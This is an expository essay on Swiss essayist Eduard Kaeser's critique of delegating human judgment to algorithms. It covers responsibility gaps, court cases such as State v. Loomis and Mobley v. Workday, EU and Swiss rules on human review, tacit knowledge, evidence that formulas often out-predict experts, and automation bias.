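# Eduard Kaeser's critique of delegating human judgment to algorithms

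## Eduard Kaeser and the question of delegated judgment

Eduard Kaeser (born 1948 in Bern) is a Swiss essayist trained in physics and philosophy. He writes about how living among machines affects people, and some of his work concerns algorithmic systems, meaning software that turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision.

Kaeser studied theoretical physics, then the history of science and philosophy, at the University of Bern, and took his doctorate in philosophy at the science faculty. According to his own *CV Eduard Kaeser*, from about 2018, he also wrote "The Stranger, the Animal, the Automaton", a second thesis of the kind that qualifies academics in German-speaking countries for a professorship. He never submitted it because his supervisor died. He taught physics and mathematics at a Gymnasium, a school that prepares pupils for university, until 2012. While teaching,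 he also wrote for newspapers and magazines, including the online magazine Journal21 and the Zurich daily *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), where he had a column series called "Conditio techno-humana". His NZZ articles include "Den Stecker ziehen" ("Pulling the Plug", February 2014), "Im digitalen Gestell" ("In the Digital Enframing", October 2014) and "Beherrschen uns Algorithmen wirklich?" ("Do Algorithms Really Rule Us?", November 2017).

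The Basel publisher Schwabe announced Kaeser's *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen* (2025), a 172-page essay collection, for December 2025. According to the publisher's blurb, the essays aim to oppose both the temptation to credit machines with consciousness and the fatalism that gives algorithms the last word. In Kaeser's thinking, the first encourages the second. In *The Jargon of Inevitability*, an NZZ essay from January 2026, Kaeser (2026) argues that people project the human concept of intelligence onto machines, then see the machines' algorithms as an independent power that is bound to surpass and dominate them.

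Kaeser also writes about subjects other than machines. In *Civilization* (Kaeser, 2026), he defends abstract principles such as equality before the law against appeals to ancestry. In other blog posts from early 2026, he discusses gene editing in China and the comparison of organisms to computers. He grants that research has blurred the border between living and computing, but warns that anyone who likens an organism to a computer underrates the organism.

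### Labour, calculation, judgment

Delegation means letting a device carry out a task or settle a question that a person used to handle. Judgment (in German *Urteilskraft*) is the ability to see what a particular case calls for, including whether a given rule fits it. Even a person with a good rule needs judgment, because the rule's author may not have had the present case in mind.

An employer has two hundred applications for one post and wants to invite ten people to interview. If the employer reads the files, picks ten and has a machine type up the names, the employer has delegated only labour. If a spreadsheet sorts all the applicants by final grade, the employer has delegated calculation: someone in the firm decided that grades matter, and anyone with the files can check the order. If a program scores each applicant using patterns in past hiring and the employer invites the ten it returns,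 the employer has delegated judgment, because nobody has asked whether the factors behind the score are the ones that matter for this person and this post.

Whether someone has delegated judgment depends less on the technology than on what they do with its output. An employer who sorts applicants by grade and invites the top ten without reading their files has also given up judgment, even though the method is very simple. If the eleventh applicant worked nights as a nurse while studying and the job is in a hospital, the grade is misleading, but noticing that takes judgment and requires someone to open the file. An employer who treats a program's ten names as one opinion and also reads the files has kept their judgment. Delegating judgment to a program does not presuppose that the program has any, since the invitations go out either way.

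This division is a reconstruction. In *Autonome Artefakte* ("Autonomous Artefacts"), a long article in the sociology journal *Soziale Welt*, Kaeser (2004) writes only of bodily and mental work that people delegate to machines, and he puts "decide" and "select" in quotation marks when he applies them to automata. He does not discuss hiring software, but he does explain how devices change the people who use them, and the shortlist is a fair test of how far that explanation applies.

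### The hammer and the clock

Kaeser considers the "classical" view of tools outdated. On this view, a sovereign user picks up a hammer, drives in a nail and puts the hammer down. Questions about sensible or responsible use concern only the user, hence the saying that a bad workman blames his tools. Between jobs, the tools in the shed are a "sleeping arsenal". In Kaeser's metaphor, newer devices have woken up, and they run without anyone at the controls. He illustrates the change by comparing a slide rule, whose user moves the parts by hand and does the calculating, with an electronic calculator, which the user operates so that *it* calculates.

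Kaeser describes the relation between a person and a device as *interference* rather than "use". He takes the word from the French sociologist Bruno Latour but does not accept Latour's wider theory, which treats people and things symmetrically. In physics, two independent trains of waves interfere when they overlap and form a single new pattern, which may look like neither of them. Kaeser thinks a person and a device likewise form a new pattern of behaviour, in which both can take on new roles. Writing with a fountain pen and editing text on a computer are different interferences, because the pen demands fine control of the hand, while at the computer the hand does little more than press and click. In the shortlist example, the ranking program likewise changes the recruiter's task as well as speeding it up. A recruiter who would have compared the people in two hundred files now checks a list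 of ten names.

Kaeser wants people to see more in the actions of devices than "mere" functioning, but the status of "subject" that he grants devices describes how people have come to deal with them and does not make them minds. He writes in brackets, without giving an argument, that a machine with a built-in self is an unfulfillable dream of roboticists.

The wave analogy fails in one respect. Ripples that cross on a pond make a new pattern only where they overlap, and each then travels on much as before, whereas Kaeser needs a change that stays with the person once the device is gone. He explains this change through habit. With practice, handling a tool becomes a bodily habit and the user no longer notices the tool. Some devices also reorganise the life around them. His standard example is the clock, which has become a custom and sets the rhythm of the day. He calls such devices normative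 because they redefine an activity as well as improving it. A ranking program is plausibly normative in this sense. In a firm that has hired by score for some years, "a strong applicant" may come to mean one with a high score.

Kaeser draws on Langdon Winner, an American philosopher of technology who wrote about the politics of artefacts, to explain how a device that people chose freely can end up setting norms for them. Most owners of cars, computers and televisions bought them more or less freely, at least in democracies, and that freedom is greatest while an innovation is new. Once the innovation has spread, it shapes how people work, travel and communicate, and they cannot do without it even though nobody forces them to own it. Kaeser therefore compares innovations to legislation, which changes the framework of public life and can fix it for generations.

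Kaeser first uses the hammer to illustrate the classical view. A few pages later he uses it to illustrate the opposite, a tool so thoroughly absorbed that people say "I drive in the nail" without mentioning the hammer. So the classical view was never quite true, even of hammers. Kaeser seems to know this, since he explains in a footnote that he avoids the word "post-classical" because he does not see a simple succession in time. The sensible reading is that devices differ in how thoroughly they are absorbed. Anyone applying his account to a piece of software then has to show how deeply it has become part of people's lives.

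### The off switch

Kaeser reports that people who voice doubts about technology are often told that they can always switch off a device that has too much influence on them. He agrees that nothing is easier, but he finds no argument more misleading, because the pattern of behaviour that the device created remains. A driver who leaves the car in the garage for a week still lives six kilometres from the supermarket. To test how far a device has lodged itself in a way of life, Kaeser asks whether it is still somehow there, and awake, when it is off or out of the way. He gives an example from his own classroom, where pupils who handed in work late after a computer crash felt unfairly treated when he blamed them alone.

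The reply applies only partly to an employer's decision software. If the firm cancelled its ranking program after a three-month trial, the recruiters would probably go back to reading files with little trouble, since no roads or timetables hold the program in place. After ten years, the firm may have let go the staff who used to read files, and the remaining recruiters may look, unprompted, for whatever the program rewarded. The program would then meet the test, because it would still influence hiring after being switched off. But this is conjecture about an imaginary firm. Kaeser works with examples and other people's field studies, including one about airline pilots and their manual skills, and doesn't measure how fast such habits form or how long they outlast the device. The reply establishes that switching off a program may not be enough, but how often that happens is an empirical question.

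For the applicants, the objection fails even without Kaeser's reply, because they never switched the program on and cannot switch it off. People who use a hammer, clock or car feel its effects themselves, and interference is a relation between a person and a device that person uses. With the shortlist, the program changes the recruiter's habits, but it also changes the prospects of applicants, who don't use it. Kaeser comes close to this point when he describes a rift between active "producer-experts" and passive "consumer-citizens", but he reaches it through automated work, where the passive side at least still operates the machine. An applicant whom a program has scored may not know that it exists. The strongest complaint on the applicant's behalf is therefore about power and has little to do with the persistence of habits.

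If a habit outlasts the device that created it, people cannot simply take or leave the device. But the reply also leaves open whether the habit is bad. Living by the clock, for example, helps people catch trains, and most of them are glad of it. A case against delegating judgment would have to show separately that the firm now makes worse decisions, that its people have lost an ability worth having, or that someone has been wronged.

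### Neither fate nor flight

Kaeser denies that the constraints created by early choices make the spread of decision software inevitable. In a 2004 article, he attacked the "vulgar determinism" of writers who describe the rise of the artificial human as unstoppable. He argues that technical surroundings are a boundary condition of modern life but do not determine what happens within it. In his view, to be a subject is to be able to choose, and every invention expresses an option. He therefore wants to replace the old question "Can we do what we want?" with "Do we want what we can do?" He calls the freedom to ask this second question *Unterscheidungsvermögen*, or discernment, which is the closest the article comes to a concept of judgment. Discernment includes knowing and valuing what it is to meet a real person when a robot double is available. An employer considering hiring software could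 likewise ask whether the firm wants to be able to hire people without reading their applications.

More than twenty years later, in the 2026 essay, Kaeser argues that talk of inevitability confuses a model with reality. In a model, if A and B hold then C must follow, but that necessity holds only within the model, which simplifies reality. A straight line may join two points on a map where the landscape has a dead end. His example is the crash of 2008, when markets did not behave as elegant economic models predicted. He writes that human beings drive the development of AI, and that those who drive it have the greatest interest in presenting it as inevitable. He names the investor Marc Andreessen as someone who wants politics to submit to technological dynamics. Once people accept that the development is inevitable, they see regulation as an obstacle to progress, and political debate dries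 up.

This argument works well against anyone who claims that adoption is inevitable, but much less well against someone who predicts only that most employers will probably adopt ranking software because it is cheap and their competitors have it. That prediction can come true even though every step in it is a human choice. The account of hardening that Kaeser takes from Winner helps explain why, since by the time a late adopter chooses, other people's choices have removed most of the alternatives. His comparison with legislation suggests a remedy, because a parliament can repeal a law that no citizen can escape alone. Kaeser does not pursue this remedy in the 2004 article. He ends it with the human body, which he calls the pivot of technical development.

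Kaeser also rejects fleeing from technology. His article opens with the German philosopher Helmut Plessner's remark that running away from the machines and back to the fields is impossible. Kaeser insists that asking whether we want what we can do is part of technology itself, not a reflex against it. He recommends a balance between using a device and not using it, or at least some idea of what not using it would mean. Walking is one of his examples. Trains and cars have made it unnecessary for many city dwellers, who can now take it up again because they want to.

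The corresponding practice for the shortlist would be to own the program and still read the files. It is harder to be confident about this practice, because the walker gets a walk in return for twenty minutes, while the recruiter gives up several days and much of the benefit goes to applicants the program would have passed over, such as the nurse at number eleven. A firm that trusts the score may never learn that it missed such applicants.

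## Who answers for a decision that a machine helped to make

If the nurse at number eleven hears about the ranking program and complains, the recruiter can blame the score, and the software company can blame the firm that bought the program. Kaeser met a small version of this problem when pupils blamed a computer crash for their late work. He thought a crash was no better an excuse than a broken pencil, and he told them that anyone who works with new media has to take precautions, such as keeping a copy on a backup diskette.

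The pupils' sense of injustice surprised him. He gradually understood that they wanted him to judge pupil and computer as a unit and divide the blame between them. In his terms, the computer had become a valid excuse as a "quasi-partner". This is another example of interference, here in how blame is assigned.

Ordinary reasoning about excuses explains most of the case without any such unit. A pupil whose bus broke down also has an excuse, and nobody proposes to judge the pupil and the bus together. The teacher asks whether the pupil could have prevented the delay, and a pupil with a diskette could have. The classroom case is better evidence for the more modest claim that teachers and pupils no longer agree on how much of a device's behaviour its user must control.

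Kaeser then turns to air traffic control. He asks who is to blame if the system produces a wrong "system decision" and no individual simply made a mistake: the developers, the heads of the computing centres, the airlines' chief executives, the politicians who approved the conditions for installing the system, or nobody in particular. He does not choose an answer and concludes only that "classical" human responsibility is hard to locate in large technical systems.

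Kaeser does not accept the computer as a moral or legal subject, although he notes that other writers discuss the idea seriously. He remarks that courts still charge the shooter and not the gun. He also grants that many failures have a fairly obvious culprit.

### How a harm could have no author

Kaeser raises these points as questions and examples. As an argument, they might run like this:

- It is fair to blame people for a decision only if they could have decided otherwise.
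- In a complex system, many people each settle a small part of the decision, and none of them settles the whole.
- The machine cannot bear blame.
- So people who delegate a decision to such a system may cause a harm for which nobody is answerable.

The first premise fits his view of a subject as someone who can choose. The rest is a reconstruction.

Also in 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias published an article that used a different argument to describe this kind of harm and gave it its usual name, the "responsibility gap". Normally the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does, because one of them can know and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that this does not hold for machines that learn. A neural network may keep changing during use, and its programmers cannot predict what it will do. He thought that if nobody has enough control, nobody can fairly be held responsible,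 and society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

The two worries call for different remedies. Kaeser's can arise even with a fixed program if enough people were involved, and a clear division of duties might resolve it. That would not resolve the worry about learning machines, which can arise even with one maker and one operator.

But Matthias's conclusion is too quick. A firm that installs a program knowing that nobody can predict what it will do has made a choice, and it can answer for that choice. People usually hold the owner of a dangerous animal responsible for a bite on the same grounds, because the owner chose to keep the animal. A narrower gap remains, since the firm took a risk with applicants in general but nobody decided against this nurse in particular.

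### Many hands

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who Is to Blame When Algorithms Err?"), call the same difficulty inside organisations the "problem of many hands", in which a group is collectively responsible but nobody can work out each member's share. Their list of people who might be responsible is longer than Kaeser's and includes the managers who introduce a system, the people who fit it into the organisation's procedures, developers, testers, outside auditors, security staff and the employees who use it. Some of these people work for other companies.

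They see the resulting gap largely as a failure of planning, and think an organisation should settle who answers for what before it introduces the software. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, they developed a guide and a digital tool to help employers and works councils do this. This is a sensible answer to the air traffic control question, because the organisation assigns duties before an accident instead of looking for a culprit afterwards.

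An accident at least partly supports them. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled by the Swiss company Skyguide, and 71 people died. Maintenance had limited the radar system, and one controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. One aircraft's collision-warning device signalled its crew to climb, while the controller told them to descend. Many people contributed to the accident, yet in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. None of them had intended the collision, but people in the company could have insisted on a second controller at night.

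Even if nobody settled the whole decision, someone may still have been able to act differently in their own part of it. Kaeser could reply that he had set individual failure aside, and that the Überlingen collision involved many such failures. It is harder to assign responsibility when everyone took reasonable care and the system still went wrong. Such cases may be rarer than his question suggests, since reasonable care includes asking what happens when the system fails.

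Even in that hard case, the law often requires someone to pay compensation. In Switzerland, the keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries the car causes, even if the keeper was not at fault. Employers are often liable for harm their staff cause at work. Courts can apply such rules without identifying one person who made the decision. Blame plausibly requires that a person could have decided otherwise, but the law can impose liability without meeting that condition.

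How much this helps depends on what the injured person wants. Money may be enough for someone with a dented car. The nurse probably also wants to know why the firm turned down the application, and wants someone to reconsider it. Adensamer and colleagues draw on a definition of accountability in which a person or organisation must explain and justify its conduct to some forum, such as a court, and may face consequences. A firm can pay compensation and still have nobody who can explain its decision.

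### Why not blame the machine?

Beschorner and Krause (2021), in *Algorithmen entscheiden nichts* ("Algorithms Decide Nothing"), call it misleading to say that algorithms "decide", because artificial intelligence lacks justifications and ideas of a good life. This gives a reason for the limit that Kaeser sets with little argument. When people blame someone, they ask for reasons and expect the person to weigh their objections. A program can list the factors that raised or lowered a score, and a newer one can write a fluent defence of the score, but on Beschorner and Krause's view neither output amounts to taking responsibility for the decision.

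In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, and people can sue them without believing that they have minds, so Kaeser needs a further reason for refusing to accept the computer as a *legal* subject. A good practical one is that a robot has only the money somebody gives it, so its makers could use its legal personality to cap what they owe.

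### A reviewer who cannot disagree

Organisations often try to close the gap in responsibility by naming a person who must approve the machine's output. Adensamer and colleagues describe how managers can introduce the software without asking the staff who will use it. The staff must then check its suggestions critically, often with little training or documentation, and usually while handling more cases in the same time. They have less influence on the result but remain just as responsible for it.

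One proposed principle is that the responsibility an organisation assigns to people must never exceed their practical power to decide. An employee who can neither overrule the system nor get anyone to change it cannot bear final responsibility for what it produces. If a recruiter's only real task is to send out the ten invitations, putting the recruiter's name on the form moves the blame to the person with the least control. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

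The principle also shows that a real reviewer would need access to the file, enough time to read it, and permission to disagree with the score without having to justify every disagreement. Reviewers who have all three may still defer to the machine because of automation bias, which a later section discusses.

### A sentence in Wisconsin

The following two cases, involving courts and employers, serve as tests of the reconstructed argument. Kaeser does not discuss either of them.

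In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated his risk as high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

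The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider the score but not to use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also ordered that reports containing a score include written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that the score is based on data about groups.

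The case is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because only the judge had the power to impose the sentence and was answerable for it to a higher court. The problem was that the judge could explain the sentence but not the score, and neither side's lawyers could tell the Supreme Court much about how COMPAS worked. Northpointe could have explained it and asked to file a brief, but the court refused. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

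The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be true, but even the judge would find it hard to check, because a high score can make the rest of a file look worse. The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who reads them learns to be careful with the number but not how far to discount it.

### A hundred rejections

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company, in a federal court in California. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the platform and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make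 the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead. She reasoned that Workday could count as employers' agent under anti-discrimination law if they had handed it their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, even if software did the work. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims concern "disparate impact", meaning a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025, she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. These rulings settled who may sue and on what legal theory, but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

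Here the parties disagree about who decided. Workday knows how its software works and each employer knows how it set the software up, so a full explanation may need both. Mobley knew neither and had to guess from the speed of a rejection that no person had read his application. The judge's reasoning about who is answerable runs counter to the gap argument. Delegation can add a defendant, since an employer does not escape the law by using an agent, and the agent may now be liable too.

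It makes sense for the law to apply to the supplier. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail bias", the prejudice of one human decision-maker, from "wholesale bias", which affects everyone the same system assesses. A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants to one firm, but a flaw in widely used software can harm the same applicant at many firms, and no single employer would see the pattern. But Mobley needed a lawyer and more than two years to get as far as he had by May 2025, and most rejected applicants would not attempt such a lawsuit.

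### What the law requires of the human reviewer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies software as high-risk if it filters job applications or helps judges apply the law to a case. Makers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority matters most here, because it rules out a reviewer who may only approve. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and justice. When they bind employers therefore depends on that amendment.

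Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has given people in the EU a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on each score. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a loan.

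Under Switzerland's revised Data Protection Act, in force since 1 September 2023, an organisation that takes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell that person. On request, it must let the person state their view and have a human review the decision, though there are exceptions, for instance if the person expressly agreed to an automated decision. Individuals who deliberately fail to give the required information risk a fine of up to 250,000 francs, but this does not make them answerable for the quality of the decision.

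The Swiss right to a review is also open to dispute when a person approves a program's choices. If a recruiter in Bern approves ten names without opening a file, the firm can argue that a person made the decision and that the nurse has no such right. The nurse could reply that the recruiter's click was not a decision, but would first have to find out about the program. The firm's specific duty to disclose an automated decision applies only if the decision was fully automated.

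## Tacit knowledge and whether judgment can become a procedure

An experienced recruiter may decide within a minute of opening the nurse's file that the applicant deserves an interview, yet struggle to say why. Such know-how is *tacit*, meaning that people show it in practice but cannot fully put it into words or rules. If judgment depends on tacit know-how, perhaps nobody can turn judgment into a procedure for a machine, however good the software gets. Kaeser's 2004 article contains much of the material for this argument, though he does not make the argument there.

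### Knowledge in the hands

Kaeser bases his account of know-how on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who described a woman with a feather in her hat. She keeps the feather clear of anything that might snap it without having to calculate, because she feels where it is just as she feels where her hand is. Kaeser concludes that a habit like hers is neither explicit knowledge nor mere automatism. She could not write down the clearances, yet she can get through doorways she has never seen before. Merleau-Ponty calls this knowledge "in the hands", which only a body in action can use.

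In a footnote, Kaeser cites Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi opened a 1966 book with the sentence "We can know more than we can tell". The blog essay *Michael Polanyi* (2026) describes this as one of the most cited ideas in AI research. Kaeser quotes a different passage, in which Polanyi argues that people who learn to use a language, a probe or a tool come to "dwell in" it as they dwell in their own bodies.

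Including language helps the argument, because the hat feather example has little in common with a hiring decision. Kaeser also cites the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whose field study of automated factories and offices found that experience could gain new importance there, as a "feel for" the flood of data on the screen. Similarly, the Polish physician Ludwik Fleck noted in the 1920s that the best diagnosticians often cannot say what guided them, except that the patient looked typical of the disease.

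### What the microscope blurs

Kaeser thinks every device both strengthens and weakens its user. A microscope shows things that the naked eye cannot see, but only in one thin plane, with anything deeper out of focus. Ordinary sight is less sharp but has what he calls "dense" depth, because people look with their whole body, from a place in their surroundings. He sees little danger that simple instruments will direct people's gaze completely, but he thinks the danger grows as people mechanise wider areas of action and decision. He states almost as a law that the more completely devices strengthen people, the more completely they weaken them.

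A diagnostic score fits this description quite well. Emergency doctors use the HEART score for patients with chest pain, giving up to two points each for the patient's story, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and a blood test. The total helps a tired doctor weigh these five things consistently, but it has no place for a wife's remark that her husband has never before agreed to see a doctor. In one respect the score is worse than the microscope, because a microscopist can see that the image is blurred and refocus, while a doctor can't tell from a total of three what the score has left out. But one of the five items is the doctor's impression of how suspicious the story sounds, so the procedure relies on judgment for one of its inputs.

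Software that writes up consultations is a newer example. According to the medical news site DocCheck, the American doctor Gordon Schiff used such a program for a year and found that it saved time but filtered out remarks that seem like small talk but can matter for a diagnosis. This is one doctor's experience, but the mechanism is the one Kaeser describes.

His claim is too strong as a general law, though. Spectacles improve sight a great deal with very little loss to the wearer. A score may also reflect more of a case than a doctor would have considered unaided.

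In Kaeser's medical examples, new instruments demand new know-how rather than simply displacing it. The stethoscope and the X-ray machine required doctors to learn new ways of listening and seeing, and keyhole surgery makes special demands on a surgeon's sense of space and touch. The corresponding skill for a diagnostic score would be a sense of when to distrust it. That skill is probably harder to acquire, because doctors must interpret an X-ray image themselves, whereas a score is already an interpretation.

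### From know-how to a limit on delegation

Put together, the argument would run:

1. Judging a particular case well requires know-how that the person judging cannot fully state.
2. To delegate a task to a machine, somebody has to state how to do it.
3. So nobody can delegate the whole of judgment to a machine.

The first premise extends Kaeser's account of bodily skill to decisions about people, and Fleck's example of diagnosticians gives it some support. The second premise is not in Kaeser's article. It was roughly true of the expert systems of the 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down the rules they gave, but the specialists often could not supply enough of them.

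In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gave a different reason for thinking that rules are not enough. He argued that a person who has a rule must still tell whether a given case falls under it. If that took a second rule, applying the second would take a third, and so on without end, so nobody could ever apply a rule. Since people do apply rules, they must at some point do so without consulting another one. Kant called this ability judgment. He thought that people can practise it but not be taught it, so a doctor may know many excellent rules and still make mistakes in applying them. Kaeser does not use this regress in the 2004 article, where he traces the limits of rules to the body and its habits.

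The regress shows that at some point a rule must be applied without a further rule, but it does not show that only a person can do this. A pocket calculator applies the rules of addition without a further rule because its circuits are built to do so. However, it cannot detect that its user should have been multiplying. Kant also held that examples sharpen judgment, and modern learning systems are trained on examples.

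### Learning from examples

A programmer can train a neural network to recognise pneumonia without a radiologist's rules. The programmer collects many thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses and has the network classify each one. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network may do well on X-rays outside the collection. Nobody has stated how to recognise pneumonia, and even the programmer may be unable to extract a usable rule from the finished network.

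This refutes the second premise. One of Polanyi's main examples of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, which people do without being able to say how. Phones now unlock by recognising faces. Engineers have largely got around the problem for tasks with plenty of examples, although the 2026 blog essay calls Polanyi's insight "arguably the deepest unsolved challenge" for building intelligent machines. The Berlin neuroscientist Haynes (2020) points out that algorithms can also learn from data sets far too large for any person to work through, and mentions AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

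A defender of the argument can limit it to cases unlike the training examples. The article *Kritik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Critique of Artificial Intelligence") argues that neural networks lack judgment because they depend totally on their training data and so are blind to everything new. "Everything" is too strong, since AlphaGo played moves that surprised professionals. The worry is more justified when the data mislead. In the 1990s, American researchers trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger.

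Kaeser subtitled a 2015 essay "On the Big Data Fetish of Correlation", and the asthma rule is a good example of a correlation that nobody should act on. But doctors caught the error because they knew why asthma patients survived and could explain it, so the case is better evidence for the value of causal understanding than for that of tacit knowledge.

The argument may still partly hold if judgment requires more than picking up patterns. Hoff (2025), who chairs the central ethics committee of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, writes that AI cannot grasp how it feels to lose the will to live, but the doctor in the room can. That seems a good reason to want a person for the conversation, but it does not show that the person can predict better than AI which patients will attempt suicide. Doctors in the room also notice things that nobody has recorded, such as how a patient walks in, though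 cameras and microphones could capture some of this.

Another possible argument for human judgment is that people have a stake in their decisions. A surgeon who will see the patient again has a motive to be careful that no program has in the same way. But fear of a lawsuit can lead the same surgeon to order pointless tests, and a recruiter has very little at stake in the applicants the firm turns away.

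Beschorner and Krause argue that algorithms cannot give reasons and therefore do not decide. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from tacit knowledge. If the best diagnosticians cannot say what guided them, a patient who wants an explanation is not much better off with them than with a neural network. A defender of human judgment who praises experts for knowing more than they can tell, but faults machines for not explaining themselves, needs to explain how the two claims are compatible. The most promising answer is that a doctor can usually give some reasons and change course when the patient objects to them.

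### When the formula predicts better

All this assumes that expert know-how leads to better decisions, but for predictions there is a lot of evidence against that. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts' own judgment with a mechanical method, such as a formula or a table. The mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent, with little difference in the rest. More experience did not close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which weakens the case that meeting the person improves judgment.

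Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for bail in 2018. New York judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and at the time the law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on the records of several hundred thousand cases. Because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back, they relied partly on comparing strict and lenient judges, who received broadly similar defendants. In their simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more missed dates. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

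The study is also relevant to tacit knowledge because the judges saw the defendants and the algorithm did not. The researchers built a second model that used only the records to predict what the judges would do, and it did better than the judges. Whatever the judges picked up from a defendant's face or manner seems, on balance, to have made their predictions worse.

Both results are about predicting an outcome that somebody had already chosen. People decided what Grove's formulas would predict, and New York's legislators made missed court dates the test for bail. An employer who wants to predict "success" in a job must first decide whether that means sales, staying for five years or being kind to patients, and more accurate predictions cannot settle that choice.

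### Doctors with and without AI

Researchers have since extended the comparison to language models, using tasks that look much more like judgment. Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, in which 92 doctors worked through five written cases and explained how they would treat each patient. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works, and the others had only the reference works. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.

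The doctors did better with the model's help, but not measurably better than the model alone, though the true difference could be several points either way. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in 2026, which would probably score higher on their own.

The trial's main weakness as a test of the argument from tacit knowledge is that it used written cases. Somebody had already met the patient, noticed what mattered and put it into words, which is where a clinician would most need tacit skill. A larger study from the same year, by the Kenyan clinic operator Penda Health and OpenAI, followed nearly 40,000 real visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without one. But the reviewers judged errors from the clinicians' notes, so they also had no access to anything left unrecorded.

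### The professor's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, a leading advocate of formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. In a 1954 book, he imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would ignore the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred among the 750 people in the sociologist's study.

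A 90 percent chance that the professor goes means odds of nine to one. A new fact makes staying at home more likely only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. If a headache is three times as common among those who stay in, it lowers the odds to three to one, and the professor will still probably go.

People who are allowed to override a formula tend to treat minor exceptions as decisive. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that experts left to themselves find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. One reason is that almost every file contains something unusual, and a vivid detail seems more informative than it is. Experts also get poor feedback. A recruiter, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, but remembers an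 unpromising one who was hired and did well.

In 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found the same pattern in hiring. They studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed about 15 percent longer once the firms used the test, but managers who more often overruled it hired people who left sooner.

The nurse at number eleven is not a clear broken-leg case, because many applicants work while they study. A firm that learns this from one file could add working hours to its formula and treat all such applicants alike, though someone still has to read files to discover what the formula lacks. For rare facts, the firm could let recruiters overrule the score only when they can name a fact the formula omits, and then track how those applicants do. That would probably prevent many bad exceptions, but it would also rule out hunches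 that a good recruiter cannot explain. On the evidence so far, most firms would lose little by giving up such hunches when the aim is to predict how long someone will stay.

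## Automation bias and the loss of skill

A firm that lets recruiters overrule a score needs recruiters who still notice when the score is wrong. Automation bias and deskilling can both stop them from noticing. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the lack of a warning, despite other available evidence. For example, a recruiter might invite all ten people on the list even though an open file shows that one of them lacks a required licence. This can happen on the program's first day. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a device has taken over the task. After ten years of using the program, a recruiter may open a file and no longer know what to look for, even if they distrusted the program completely throughout that time.

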